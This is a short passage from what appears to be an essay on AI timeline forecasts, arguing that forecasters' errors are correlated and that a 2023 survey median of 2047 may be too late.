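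The shift that Sarma and colleagues describe also suggests that forecasters' errors are correlated. All four forecasts in the table moved earlier, but if their errors were independent, some would probably have moved later. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 may also be too late, but we can't tell from test scores how much too late, because scores can rise quickly long before AI outperforms people at every task.
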